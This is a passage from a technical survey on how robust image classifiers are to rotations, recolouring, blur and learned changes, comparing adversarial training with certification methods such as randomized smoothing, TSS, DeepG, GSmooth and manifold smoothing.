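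| Training | Unaltered | All five attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The gain over ℓ2 training is large, but accuracy on unaltered images fell another 2.7 points, to 16.5 points below that of an undefended model. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training had only a slight advantage over joint training, which uses the worst of four attacks. Joint training reached 21.4% accuracy against all four attacks together and 84.0% on unaltered images. The comparable perceptual model reached 21.9% and 82.4%, in about a quarter of the training time.

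The last column shows a serious problem for the method. Accuracy is almost zero against an attack that also has to stay within an LPIPS limit. The attack measures that distance with a separate network, AlexNet, whereas the model in the table trained on distances computed from its own activations. But a second model, trained on AlexNet's distances, did no better, with 1.6% accuracy. The training improved resistance only to five weaker attacks.

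LPIPS may also not measure what people see. Laidlaw and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements, whereas Fazlija and colleagues rarely found a correlation above 0.3 for any automated measure. Both figures can be right, because the first compares averages over groups of attacked images and the second compares individual images. LPIPS may therefore rank types of attack well but be a poor way to limit how much any one image visibly changes.

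### Training on composed changes

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, returned to a fixed list of transformations but let the attacker apply all of them in sequence. The list has hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, with an optional ℓ∞ step. Order matters because brightening an image until its highlights turn pure white and then darkening it destroys different details than darkening it first. The attack therefore searches for a damaging order as well as damaging settings. It gives each transformation a weight for each position in the sequence, adjusts the weights by gradient steps, and uses them to choose the order.

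These are the results for CIFAR-10, all with the same network architecture:

| Training | Unaltered | Five semantic changes | The same plus ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Perceptual | 82.4% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Composed changes | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% |

Pixel training halved accuracy under the semantic changes. The standard model kept 46% of its original accuracy and the pixel-trained model kept 24%, so the pixel-trained model's lower starting accuracy doesn't account for the difference. On ImageNet, accuracy was also lower with ℓ∞ training (9.0%) than with standard training (20.6%), while composed training reached 38.9%. Under hue changes alone, the pixel-trained ImageNet model scored 38.1%, compared with 50.9% for the standard model.

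Perceptual training did well against warping and mild recolouring, but the perceptual row shows that it did worse against this larger set of changes than no defence. Its protection is evidently limited too, though it covers a wider range of changes than a pixel ball does.

Composed training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and by 16 on ImageNet, where the model scored 60.0% against 76.1% for standard training. Hsiung and colleagues had to start from a pixel-trained model because training from scratch was unstable. They also tested on the same five transformations they trained on, so the 66.0% doesn't measure robustness to a sixth. The attack searches for its rotation angle with ten gradient steps, a kind of search that Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable, so the true worst-case figures could be much lower for every row of the table.

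Kaufmann and colleagues tested a combination that requires less computation. They added PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and other patterns, to ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy on unseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy on unmodified images rose from 89.3% to 91.4%.

### Concept bottlenecks and robot policies

More recent tests on other kinds of model show how much the answer depends on how the tester looks for failures. They don't measure transfer from pixel training, since the models had none.

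A concept bottleneck is a classifier that first predicts named features, such as a bird's wing colour, and then uses them to predict the label. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared bottlenecks with ordinary classifiers on generated images. Their "geometric" changes perturb the generator's latent code rather than rotate the image, and their "semantic" changes switch named concepts on or off before the generator produces the image.

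Random changes to bird images switched the bottleneck's label more often than the ordinary classifier's at every strength tested, but only the difference with five concepts switched remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues searched for damaging changes, the bottleneck was less robust than the ordinary classifier to attacks on the concepts but more robust to attacks on the latent code, an advantage that random testing alone would have missed.

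The semantic results need careful interpretation because switching five of the generator's 15 bird concepts may well produce a different species, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. On an easier ten-class dataset, both models were almost perfectly stable. Making the classes more similar affected stability more than the choice of model did, and adding concepts had no consistent effect.

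*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It alters simulated household tasks in seven ways, including camera position, lighting, object layout and the robot's starting pose. Some models' success rates fell from about 95% on the original tasks to below 30% after modest changes to the camera or starting pose. These failures occurred under ordinary variation, since nobody had optimised the changes against the models.

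Rewording the instruction, however, did little harm. Further tests suggested that this was because the models made little use of the instruction. Such a robot will also continue with the old task when someone asks for a new one, much as an over-trained digit classifier gives the same answer after the digit has changed.

*Eva-VLA* (2025) searches for conditions that make the robot fail, instead of sampling conditions. It treats object positions, lighting and printed patches as continuous parameters and optimises them without using the model's gradients. Every kind of change produced failure rates above 60%, and moving or turning objects raised the rate to 97.8% on long tasks. The two benchmarks use different models and limits, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure how much the search raised the failure rate. Measuring that would require running random sampling and optimisation on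 the same policy, over the same range of camera angles and lights, as Engstrom and colleagues did for rotations.

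## How can a certificate cover a known transformation such as rotation?

A certificate for rotation has to cover every angle in a range, including those that nobody tries. Engstrom and colleagues searched for damaging rotations on a grid of angles, which leaves the angles between grid points unchecked. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who tries a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees. Even if the classifier is right at 30° and at the next angle, 30.00009°, it may still be wrong somewhere between the two.

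### Votes over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is the certification method that copes best with large networks, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it as the state of the art for that reason. It turns any classifier h into a new classifier H that decides by vote. To label an image x, H adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs h on the result, repeats this with fresh noise, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that H gives x + δ the same label as x whenever the Euclidean length of δ is less than

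R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here p_A is the probability that h gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gives the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If there are two classes and p_A is 90%, then p_B is 10% and R = 1.28σ.

The proof looks for the classifier that δ would hurt most. Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All the defender knows about h is that it gives the winning label to a share p_A of the original cloud. The worst classifier that fits this description has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the cloud crosses it by the shortest route. With two classes, the winning label's share then falls to

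Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can enlarge this radius without knowing more about h. For any δ longer than R, some classifier has the same vote shares around x and still makes H change its answer at x + δ.

In practice the defender must estimate p_A from a finite number of noisy copies, and uses a cautious lower limit. If all 100 copies in a sample get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 93.3%, which caps the radius at 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies that all get the same label, the cap rises to about 3.8σ. Because p_A is estimated from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It applies to the voting classifier H, not to the network h.

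### A brightness change of length 149

Suppose an attacker brightens a picture by adding the same number b to every pixel value. The defender can smooth over b instead of over the pixels, by adding one random number to every pixel value for each vote. With σ = 0.3 and a 90% vote, the formula above certifies every b up to 0.384 in either direction, or about 98 of the 255 steps between black and white. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a shift of that size has a Euclidean length of 0.384 × √150,528, or about 149.

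Pixel smoothing certifies radii far smaller than 149. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images within a radius of 0.5, 37% within 1 and 12% within 3. Raising every pixel value by one step out of 255 is a change of length 1.5, so a radius of 3 allows just under two steps. To reach 149 with a 90% vote, the defender would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 116 to pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would leave no trace of the picture. By the optimality result, no proof that uses only the votes under pixel noise can certify a larger radius.

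### Wrong labels with valid certificates

An attacker can also exploit the certificate itself. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which searches for a changed image that gets both a wrong label and a large certified radius. The attack averages the loss over hundreds of noisy copies of the changed image, so that the classifier assigns nearly all of them the same wrong class. To keep the change hard to notice, it penalises changes that differ abruptly between neighbouring pixels, shift any colour channel by a large average amount, or differ between channels. The result looks like a soft shadow across the picture. It is still an additive perturbation, with a separate value for each pixel, but it is far larger than the certificate covers.

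The table gives the average certified radius for ordinary images with the classifier's usual labels and for attacked images with wrong labels.

| Data | Noise σ | Ordinary images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

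According to the accompanying text, the attacked images generally have larger radii, but on ImageNet that holds only at the lowest noise level. The search there covered only ten of 999 target classes, so a fuller one might have done better. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks that give deterministic certificates for changes of up to 8/255. About 33% of the attacked images received a certified wrong label, while only 28% to 29% of ordinary images received a certified correct label.

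The attack doesn't contradict the theorem, as Ghiasi and colleagues point out, because a certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is right. If the original image has radius R₁ for the right label and the attacked one has radius R₂ for a wrong label, the two certified balls cannot overlap, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least R₁ + R₂. The attack does show that a large radius is not enough reason to accept a submitted image as genuine or correctly labelled.

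### Smoothing over the parameter

Li and colleagues built TSS, the system mentioned earlier for its brightness results, around the idea of smoothing over the transformation's parameter. For each vote, the defender applies the transformation with a random parameter β. If the attacker has already applied it with parameter α, the network sees g(g(x, α), β). Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter γ:

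g(g(x, α), β) = g(x, γ)

In the simplest case, called additive, γ = α + β. The attack then only shifts the centre of the defender's random parameters by α. The bell-curve argument works as before, except that the random samples are now parameters and the radius is in units of brightness or distance. The brightness example is additive because adding b₁ and then b₂ is the same as adding b₁ + b₂.

Gaussian blur qualifies because blurring twice equals blurring once with the squared blur radii added together. Blur only goes in one direction, so Li and colleagues draw the random parameter from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. For an exponential distribution with mean m and two classes, the certified squared radius is

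m ln[ 1 / (2(1 − p_A)) ]

A 90% vote certifies a squared radius of 1.6m. The ImageNet experiment used m = 10 and had a target squared radius of 36, which requires a vote of at least 98.6%.

Translation is nearly additive. Shifting a picture by 2 pixels and then by 3 moves it by 5, but something has to fill the empty edge. With black padding, whatever the first shift pushes out of the frame is lost, and shifting back doesn't restore it. Li and colleagues pad with mirrored pixels and class that shift as additive. But mirrored padding also loses the edge columns, and shifts add exactly only if columns that leave on one side come back on the other. A defender who is worried about this can try every whole-pixel shift, because there are finitely many.

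Brightness combined with contrast needs an extra step. TSS first adds b to every pixel value and then multiplies by eᵏ. Doing this with (k₁, b₁) and then with (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁+k₂) ( x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂ )

A change of contrast and brightness is resolvable, but the attacker's contrast change k₁ rescales the defender's random brightness b₂, so the attack changes the spread of the noise as well as its centre. Li and colleagues prove a lemma that limits how much the change of spread can reduce the vote share, then apply the usual argument for a shifted centre to the reduced share. If the attacker lowers contrast by 20%, the defender's brightness noise becomes 25% wider. In the worst case, all the wrong votes come from the extremes of the bell curve, and a 90% vote share falls to 81%. Raising contrast by 20% narrows the noise and lowers a 90% share by at most two percentage points.

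These proofs leave out clipping, which turns over-bright highlights pure white and loses their detail. If an attacker submits an ordinary image file with clipped highlights, the certificate therefore doesn't cover it.

### Filling the gaps between angles

Rotating a digital image by 15° twice leaves it slightly blurrier than rotating it by 30° once, although the two are geometrically equivalent. After a rotation, most of the new pixel positions fall between old ones, so the software fills them with weighted averages of neighbouring values, and two rotations average twice. Since no single rotation reproduces the result, rotation is not resolvable, and the same is true of resizing.

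The repair in TSS goes back to pixel noise:

1. Choose N angles spread across the range, and rotate the image to each of them.
2. Smooth each rotated image with pixel noise, check that all of them get the original label, and note the smallest certified radius R.
3. Calculate an upper limit M on the pixel distance between any rotation in the range and the nearest of the N chosen ones.
4. If M is less than R, every rotation in the range lies inside one of the certified balls.

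A pixel certificate is far too small to cover a 30-degree rotation of an image. However, it only has to cover the small difference between copies of the image rotated to neighbouring angles, and that difference is an additive perturbation.

The limit M has to hold at every angle, so sampling alone can't establish it. Li and colleagues place n further angles in each gap, measure the pixel distances there, and add a margin for the angles in between. The margin comes from a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. For rotation, they derive this constant from the image's contrast and how far each pixel is from the centre. On CIFAR-10, with N = 556 and n = 200, the defender measures about 110,000 distances but needs votes at only 556 angles. Measuring a distance takes little compute, while each vote can take up to 10,000 runs of the network.

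To avoid sudden jumps at the corners, TSS also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame. This removes about 21% of a square image.

The table shows the main results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The middle column gives the guaranteed minimum accuracy, with 99.9% confidence for each image. The last two columns give measured accuracy under the stronger of two attacks that search for damaging settings.

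| Change | Range | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Resizing | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
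| Rotation and brightness | ±30°, ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| The same plus pixel changes | ℓ2 length up to 0.05 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 14.0% |

Smoothing against brightness changes lowers accuracy only slightly. The TSS classifier scored 72.2% on unaltered photographs, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network, and its guaranteed accuracy under brightness changes was 70.0%. The 21.8% given earlier for the undefended network under random brightness changes comes from the paper's text, but its results table gives 19.6%.

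Rotation is much harder to certify. The classifier has to work under heavy pixel noise, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs to 46.2%, and its certified accuracy was 30.4%. Halving the noise raised accuracy on unaltered photographs to 55.6%, but the pixel certificates became too small to fill the gaps, and certified accuracy fell to 9.8%. Doubling the original noise lowered both figures, to 32.2% and 20.0%. Under attack, the certified classifier did no better than the undefended one against rotation and worse against resizing. It did better only when the attacker could also change brightness. The guarantee is still useful, since a better search for attacks could lower the undefended network's 37.0% accuracy but can't push the certified one much below 30.4%. Certifying a single ImageNet photograph took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

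Testers also compute certified accuracy from the unaltered image, which a deployed system doesn't have. This makes no difference for pixel balls, because if the attacked image is within R of the original, the original is also within R of the attacked image. But the sharp original isn't a blurred version of the submitted image, so a blur certificate computed for the submitted image wouldn't cover the original.

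### Drawing lines around every pixel

Aircraft makers may not accept a guarantee that holds with 99.9% confidence. Deterministic methods give guarantees that don't depend on chance, and they certify the network itself instead of a vote over its predictions. But they require access to the network's weights and an architecture that a verifier (a program that proves facts about a network's outputs) can handle.

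*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which encloses the possible values of each pixel between two straight lines. The paper gives the example of one pixel in a picture of a digit that turns by an angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees. At five sampled angles between 0.1 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44. DeepG then uses linear programming to find the highest line that stays at or below all five points, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ.

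That line may cross the true curve between the samples. DeepG therefore bounds how fast the gap between the line and the curve can change, splits the range of angles into smaller and smaller pieces, and proves that the line is at most 0.08 too high, within a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by the sum, 0.10, gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which lies below the curve at every angle. DeepG finds an upper line in the same way. Once it has both lines for every pixel, it passes them to the verifier.

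The lines also allow many images that no rotation could produce, and the verifier adds its own approximations, so it may fail to certify a robust network. DeepG bounds the whole sequence of operations at once, whereas earlier methods lost precision by calculating a range of values after each operation, such as the rotation and then the averaging.

Semantify-NN, by Mohapatra and colleagues, rewrites the transformation as extra layers at the front of the network. For example, as hue moves round the colour wheel, the red, green and blue values rise and fall along straight segments, which a sum of ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) reproduces exactly. The enlarged network takes the hue setting as its input and returns class scores, so any verifier built for norm balls can check a range of settings. Saturation, lightness, contrast and rotation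 get similar layers, and clipping is easy to include. The certified ranges were about 100 to 1,000 times larger than those found by converting the colour change into a pixel ball and verifying that, and splitting the range into pieces enlarged them by a further 100% to 300%. The method requires a formula made of operations for which the verifier has linear bounds. Rotation involves sines, cosines and products, and bounding each separately gives a loose result.

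Li and colleagues compared these methods with TSS in 2021. GSmooth, a later smoothing method for transformations without a formula, is included for comparison. All figures are certified accuracy, and ≤ marks results that the comparison gives only as upper limits or for an easier setting.

| Change | Data | TSS | GSmooth | DeepG | Semantify-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±50° | Digits | 97.4% | 95.7% | ≤85.8% | ≤92.5% |
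| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 65.6% | 62.5% | – |
| Rotation, ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | – | 10.6% | ≤49.4% |
| Resizing, ±30% | Digits | 97.2% | 95.9% | 85.0% | – |
| Resizing, ±30% | CIFAR-10 | 58.8% | 54.3% | 0.0% | – |

The networks differ from column to column, so the table compares whole systems, not just proofs. Time limits also affect the results. The methods compared with TSS had 1,000 seconds per image, and DeepG's results depend heavily on how finely it can divide the range of angles in the time available.

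*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that dependence. It presents Super-DeepG, developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to verify networks that find runways during landing. For rotations of digits within ±30°, the original DeepG certified 86% of images with steps of 6 degrees and 98% with steps of 1 degree. The finer steps took 211 seconds per image, whereas Super-DeepG reached the same 98% in 0.4 seconds. On CIFAR-10 within ±10°, both certified 65% of images, DeepG in 2,390 seconds and Super-DeepG in 7.6 seconds. Super-DeepG replaces the linear programming with a direct formula, based on a proof that the best line must pass through one of the sampled points. It also uses a fixed fine mesh instead of step-by-step subdivision, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once. Part of the speed-up comes from this hardware,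 because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes another successor to DeepG. This method encloses each pixel's curve between bent lines instead of straight ones. In steps of 6 degrees, it certified 91% of the digits, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG, but Super-DeepG certified more with finer steps. The bent-line method's solver also scales poorly to large networks.

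Scaling to larger images remains the weak point. In its largest test, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations within ±5°. The test used TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images, and a network that had not been trained for rotations. Five years earlier, TSS had certified 30.4% of full-size ImageNet photographs within ±30°, although it used a specially trained classifier and gave a weaker kind of guarantee.

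### Changes without a formula

Zoom blur, defocus blur and pixelation are common in real photographs, but they have no simple formula from which to derive a certificate. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate such a change and then certify the imitation. One part of the network encodes the parameter δ and another encodes the picture x. The network adds the two codes together, and a third part turns the sum into the changed picture:

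g(x, δ) ≈ D( F₁(δ) + F₂(x) )

The parameter enters by addition, so the smoothing argument almost works inside the network. It would work perfectly if encoding an already changed picture always gave the original picture's code plus a fixed multiple of the parameter. To cover the departure from this, Hao and colleagues add a second kind of noise to the internal code. With standard deviations σ₁ for the parameter and σ₂ for the code, the certified radius is

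R = [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ] / (2M), where M = max √( 1/σ₁² + r²/σ₂² )

Here r measures the departure, and the maximum is over the permitted parameters. If r is zero, M = 1/σ₁ and the formula becomes the one for Gaussian smoothing. If r/σ₂ is as large as 1/σ₁, the radius shrinks by a factor of √2. More internal noise reduces this shrinkage but blurs the images, which makes the votes worse.

A certificate for the imitation is useful only if the imitation is accurate. Hao and colleagues prove that if the imitated picture is always within distance e of the real one, the radius for the real transformation is at least R(1 − Ae), where A depends on the imitating network and not on the classifier. They apply this correction to their results. Both the error limit e and the maximum in M must hold for every permitted parameter. If either comes from testing a sample of parameters, those between the samples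 go unchecked, as in the grid search, and the result is an estimate.

On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 45.3% of images against pixelation, 44.6% against zoom blur and 25.0% against defocus blur. The earlier methods could not certify any images against these transformations. GSmooth did slightly worse than TSS on rotation and resizing, which Hao and colleagues attribute to TSS's more careful Lipschitz bounds. They tested only small images.

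All these methods need someone to name the transformation in advance. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, try to avoid this by taking the directions of change from the data. For each image, they find the 500 most similar training images, measure how those vary, and add noise in the same proportions. The certified region is an ellipsoid, longer in directions where the neighbours differ more and shorter where they differ less. With σ = 0.5, the method certified a smile-detection network on 92% of 100 test faces, compared with 45% for ordinary pixel smoothing.

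The comparison favours the new method because the same σ means much more noise in ordinary smoothing, where every pixel gets the full amount, and because Niazi and colleagues did not retrain the network to cope with noise, as users of pixel smoothing normally do. The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 directions and has no thickness in any other, so an attacker who changes one pixel very slightly will usually move the image outside it.

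A more serious problem is that the proof keeps the noise fixed at the shape calculated for the original image, while a deployed system given only an altered image would calculate the shape from that image's neighbours. The certificate doesn't cover the resulting classifier. It can show that a prediction is stable around an image the defender already has, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who alters the image before the defender receives it.

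## What does a certificate over learned variations guarantee?

GSmooth imitates blurs that a computer can also produce exactly, so it could measure how far each imitation was from the exact blur. Nobody can measure this error for ageing, weather or artistic style, because no program produces the true result. The best available description of such a change is usually a model that has learned it from examples.

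A guarantee about a learned change therefore depends on two claims. Let S(x) be the set of images the model can produce from x within some limit, and T(x) the set of images that real snow or real ageing could produce. A certificate proves that the prediction is the same for every image in S(x). To conclude that real snow won't change the prediction, we also need S(x) to contain every image in T(x). A proof about the network can't solve this coverage problem because T(x) has no mathematical definition, so coverage has to be tested on photographs.

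The proof often uses familiar verification tools. As in Semantify-NN, the generator g becomes extra layers in front of the classifier h, and a verifier checks the combined network h(g(z)) over a set of codes z. The proof is valid whether or not g produces realistic images.

### Paths through a latent space

The simplest set of codes is a line segment. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, use one to check whether a baldness classifier's output changes as a head turns. They encode a photograph and its mirror image as e₁ and e₂. The codes in between, e₁ + t(e₂ − e₁) for t from 0 to 1, decode into what look like pictures of the head at intermediate angles.

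Many verifiers can't handle this set because they enclose the possible images in a convex shape, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex shape that includes a face and its mirror image must also include their pixel-by-pixel average, which doesn't look like a real head. The classifier may misclassify that average, and then the verifier can't prove anything, even if the classifier is right at every angle.

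Mirman and colleagues follow the path itself. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, a straight segment bends only where a unit switches on or off. An earlier method, ExactLine, tracks every bend and gives an exact answer, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Their method, ApproxLine, replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a box that contains them and keeps the longer pieces exact. This lets it verify networks with nearly 100,000 neurons.

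ApproxLine can also prove that a label holds on at least some share of the path. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, a ReLU layer turns a path of four pieces into six. ApproxLine puts five of them, which make up 60% of the path, into one box. Every point in the box gets the desired label, but part of the sixth piece doesn't, so the label holds on at least 60% of the path. Unlike an estimate from random points, this bound can't be higher than the true share.

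The percentage measures distance between codes, so 60% of that distance may not be 60% of the head's turn. The path also starts at the decoder's copy of the face, which the classifier may label differently from the photograph. A path along which the head turns doesn't necessarily include images where it turns and tilts at once.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) introduces GCERT, which first adjusts the generator to meet two conditions. Moving the code in one direction should change only one attribute, and that attribute should change continuously as the code moves. A direction and a maximum distance then define a segment that contains every intermediate version of the change, which existing verifiers can check. Both conditions concern how the generator arranges its own images, so a generator trained only on light snow could meet them perfectly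 and still produce a segment that doesn't include heavy snow.

### Learning the set from pairs of photographs

Wong and Kolter address coverage more directly by training on pairs of an image x and a changed version x̃, such as the same room under different lighting. Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder maps each pair to a distribution over codes and a decoder is trained to reproduce x̃ from x and one of those codes. A penalty keeps the encoder's distribution close to a second one that the model predicts from x alone. S(x) contains every image the decoder can produce from x and a code within distance ε of the second distribution's centre, measured in units of that distribution's spread.

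They want the set S(x) to have two properties. The "necessary subset" property, an approximate form of coverage, requires some picture in S(x) to be within a small error of x̃. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires randomly drawn codes to give the real changes a high probability. This second property matters more for generating training data than for worst-case guarantees.

"Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning" proves that successful training implies the necessary subset property. If training scores well, the decoder's squared error, averaged over the proposed codes, is at most a small number D. Any region that holds a share 1 − α of those codes must then contain a code with an error of at most D/(1 − α), since otherwise the errors in that region alone would push the average above D. With α = 0.1, the limit is 1.11D. The penalty keeps this region near the predicted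 centre, which determines how large ε has to be.

The theorem covers only pairs on which the model reaches that score, so the error on new images must be measured. For CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog and blur, the average test error was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical difference is 0.07 per value, or 18/255, and the Euclidean distance is about 3.9. A certificate for the nearest image in S(x) covers the real image only if the prediction is also stable across that distance, and pixel certificates rarely extend that far.

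The guarantee also depends on the radius ε. Wong and Kolter tested radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoded corruptions. The largest ball therefore excludes the codes of a quarter of the corruptions, although another code inside the ball may produce a similar image.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | Real corruptions | Three corruptions left out of training | Worst case in S(x), ε = 3.9 | Worst case in S(x), ε = 10.2 |
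|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the real corruptions | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Adversarial, within S(x) | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The attacks in the last two columns come from the same learned set that the bottom row's model was trained on, so those columns provide no evidence of coverage. The left-out corruptions are more informative. Training on the learned set gave 89.9% accuracy on them, compared with 68.1% for standard training.

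The results for lighting are less encouraging, because greater robustness to the learned changes came with lower accuracy on real ones. The model learned from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and the task was to label the materials in a picture. Compared with ordinary training on the relit photographs, adversarial training within S(x) raised worst-case accuracy at ε = 17 from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy on real relit photographs from 45.2% to 41.7%.

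A tester can estimate coverage by collecting new pairs. If all of n randomly chosen pairs fall within the tolerance, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of all pairs from the same source fall outside it, or 0.3% for 1,000 pairs. This may be good enough for ordinary weather, but an attacker who can choose the conditions will look for ones that fall outside the tolerance. A guarantee that relies on sampled coverage therefore holds only for typical changes, even if the proof covers the worst case inside S(x).

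### Noise shaped by similar faces

Randomized Manifold Smoothing, the method of Niazi and colleagues, has no trained generator. Its noise follows the variation among an image's 500 nearest training images. To derive the certified region, split this variation into perpendicular directions u₁ to u_m, with variances λ₁ to λ_m. Any image that the noise can produce has the form

x′ = x + v₁√λ₁ u₁ + … + v_m√λ_m u_m

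where v_j is the number of standard deviations that the image has moved in direction j. In these units the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so the usual smoothing theorem applies to v. It certifies every v whose length is at most r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), that is,

v₁² + … + v_m² ≤ r²

In pixels, this region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λ_j from x in direction u_j.

The ellipsoid is small. Niazi and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image, which caps r at about 1.5σ, or 0.75 for σ = 0.5. The average r on CelebA faces was 0.68, so a face can move 0.68 standard deviations along any one direction. But real neighbours differ from it in at least 500 directions, and each adds about 1 to the squared distance on average. A typical neighbour is therefore at least √500, or about 22, units away, and the certificate covers roughly 3% of that distance.

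A certificate doesn't need to reach the neighbours, since they are mostly other people. Still, the certified changes are much smaller than those in the paper's illustrations, which show noisy copies with different smiles, eye shapes and skin tones. At σ = 0.5, such a copy is typically about 11 units from the original, far outside the certified region. The proof covers the vote over these copies, not the prediction for each one. Because the classifier's task was to detect smiles, a copy with a different smile may also deserve a different label.

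The gap between 92% and 45% certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 also needs careful interpretation. The pixel-smoothed classifier had collapsed to answering "no smile" every time, which was right for 45 of the 100 faces. Because its answer never changed, its votes were unanimous, so it never abstained and its average radius was 0.75, the highest possible.

The noise was also far stronger for pixel smoothing, with an average length of about 194 in pixel space, compared with 30 for the new method. Niazi and colleagues ran two further comparisons to separate the effect of length from the effect of direction:

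| Noise | Certified accuracy, σ = 0.5 | Certified accuracy, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels, same σ | 45% | 45% |
| All pixels, same length as the new method | 80% | 47% |
| Neighbours' directions only, same length, equal in each | 89% | 82% |
| Randomized Manifold Smoothing | 91% | 86% |

Matching the length of the noise removes 35 of the 46 points of difference at σ = 0.5, but almost none at σ = 1, where most of the gain comes from restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions. Scaling each direction by its variance adds only two to four points, which is two to four of the 100 faces.

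Recalculating the noise for each incoming image, as a deployed system would have to, can make certificates false unless the noise changes slowly from one input to the next, as Peter Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2022. Niazi and colleagues reply that they estimate the noise covariance at each image x and keep it fixed around that image. The theorem is then correct, but it applies to a different classifier around each image.

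A one-dimensional example shows how the certificate can fail. Suppose h answers A for inputs between −1 and 1, and B otherwise. At x = 0, noise with standard deviation 0.5 gives A about 95% of the votes and a certified radius of 0.84. If an attacker moves the input to x′ = 0.5, A would still get 84% of the votes under the same noise. But if the neighbours of x′ vary more and the standard deviation rises to 3, A gets only 26% and the system answers B, even though x′ is well inside the certified radius. The paper's convergence theorems don't rule this out. They show that the estimated ellipsoid at x approaches an ideal one as data accumulate, but they don't limit how much the noise differs between x and x′.

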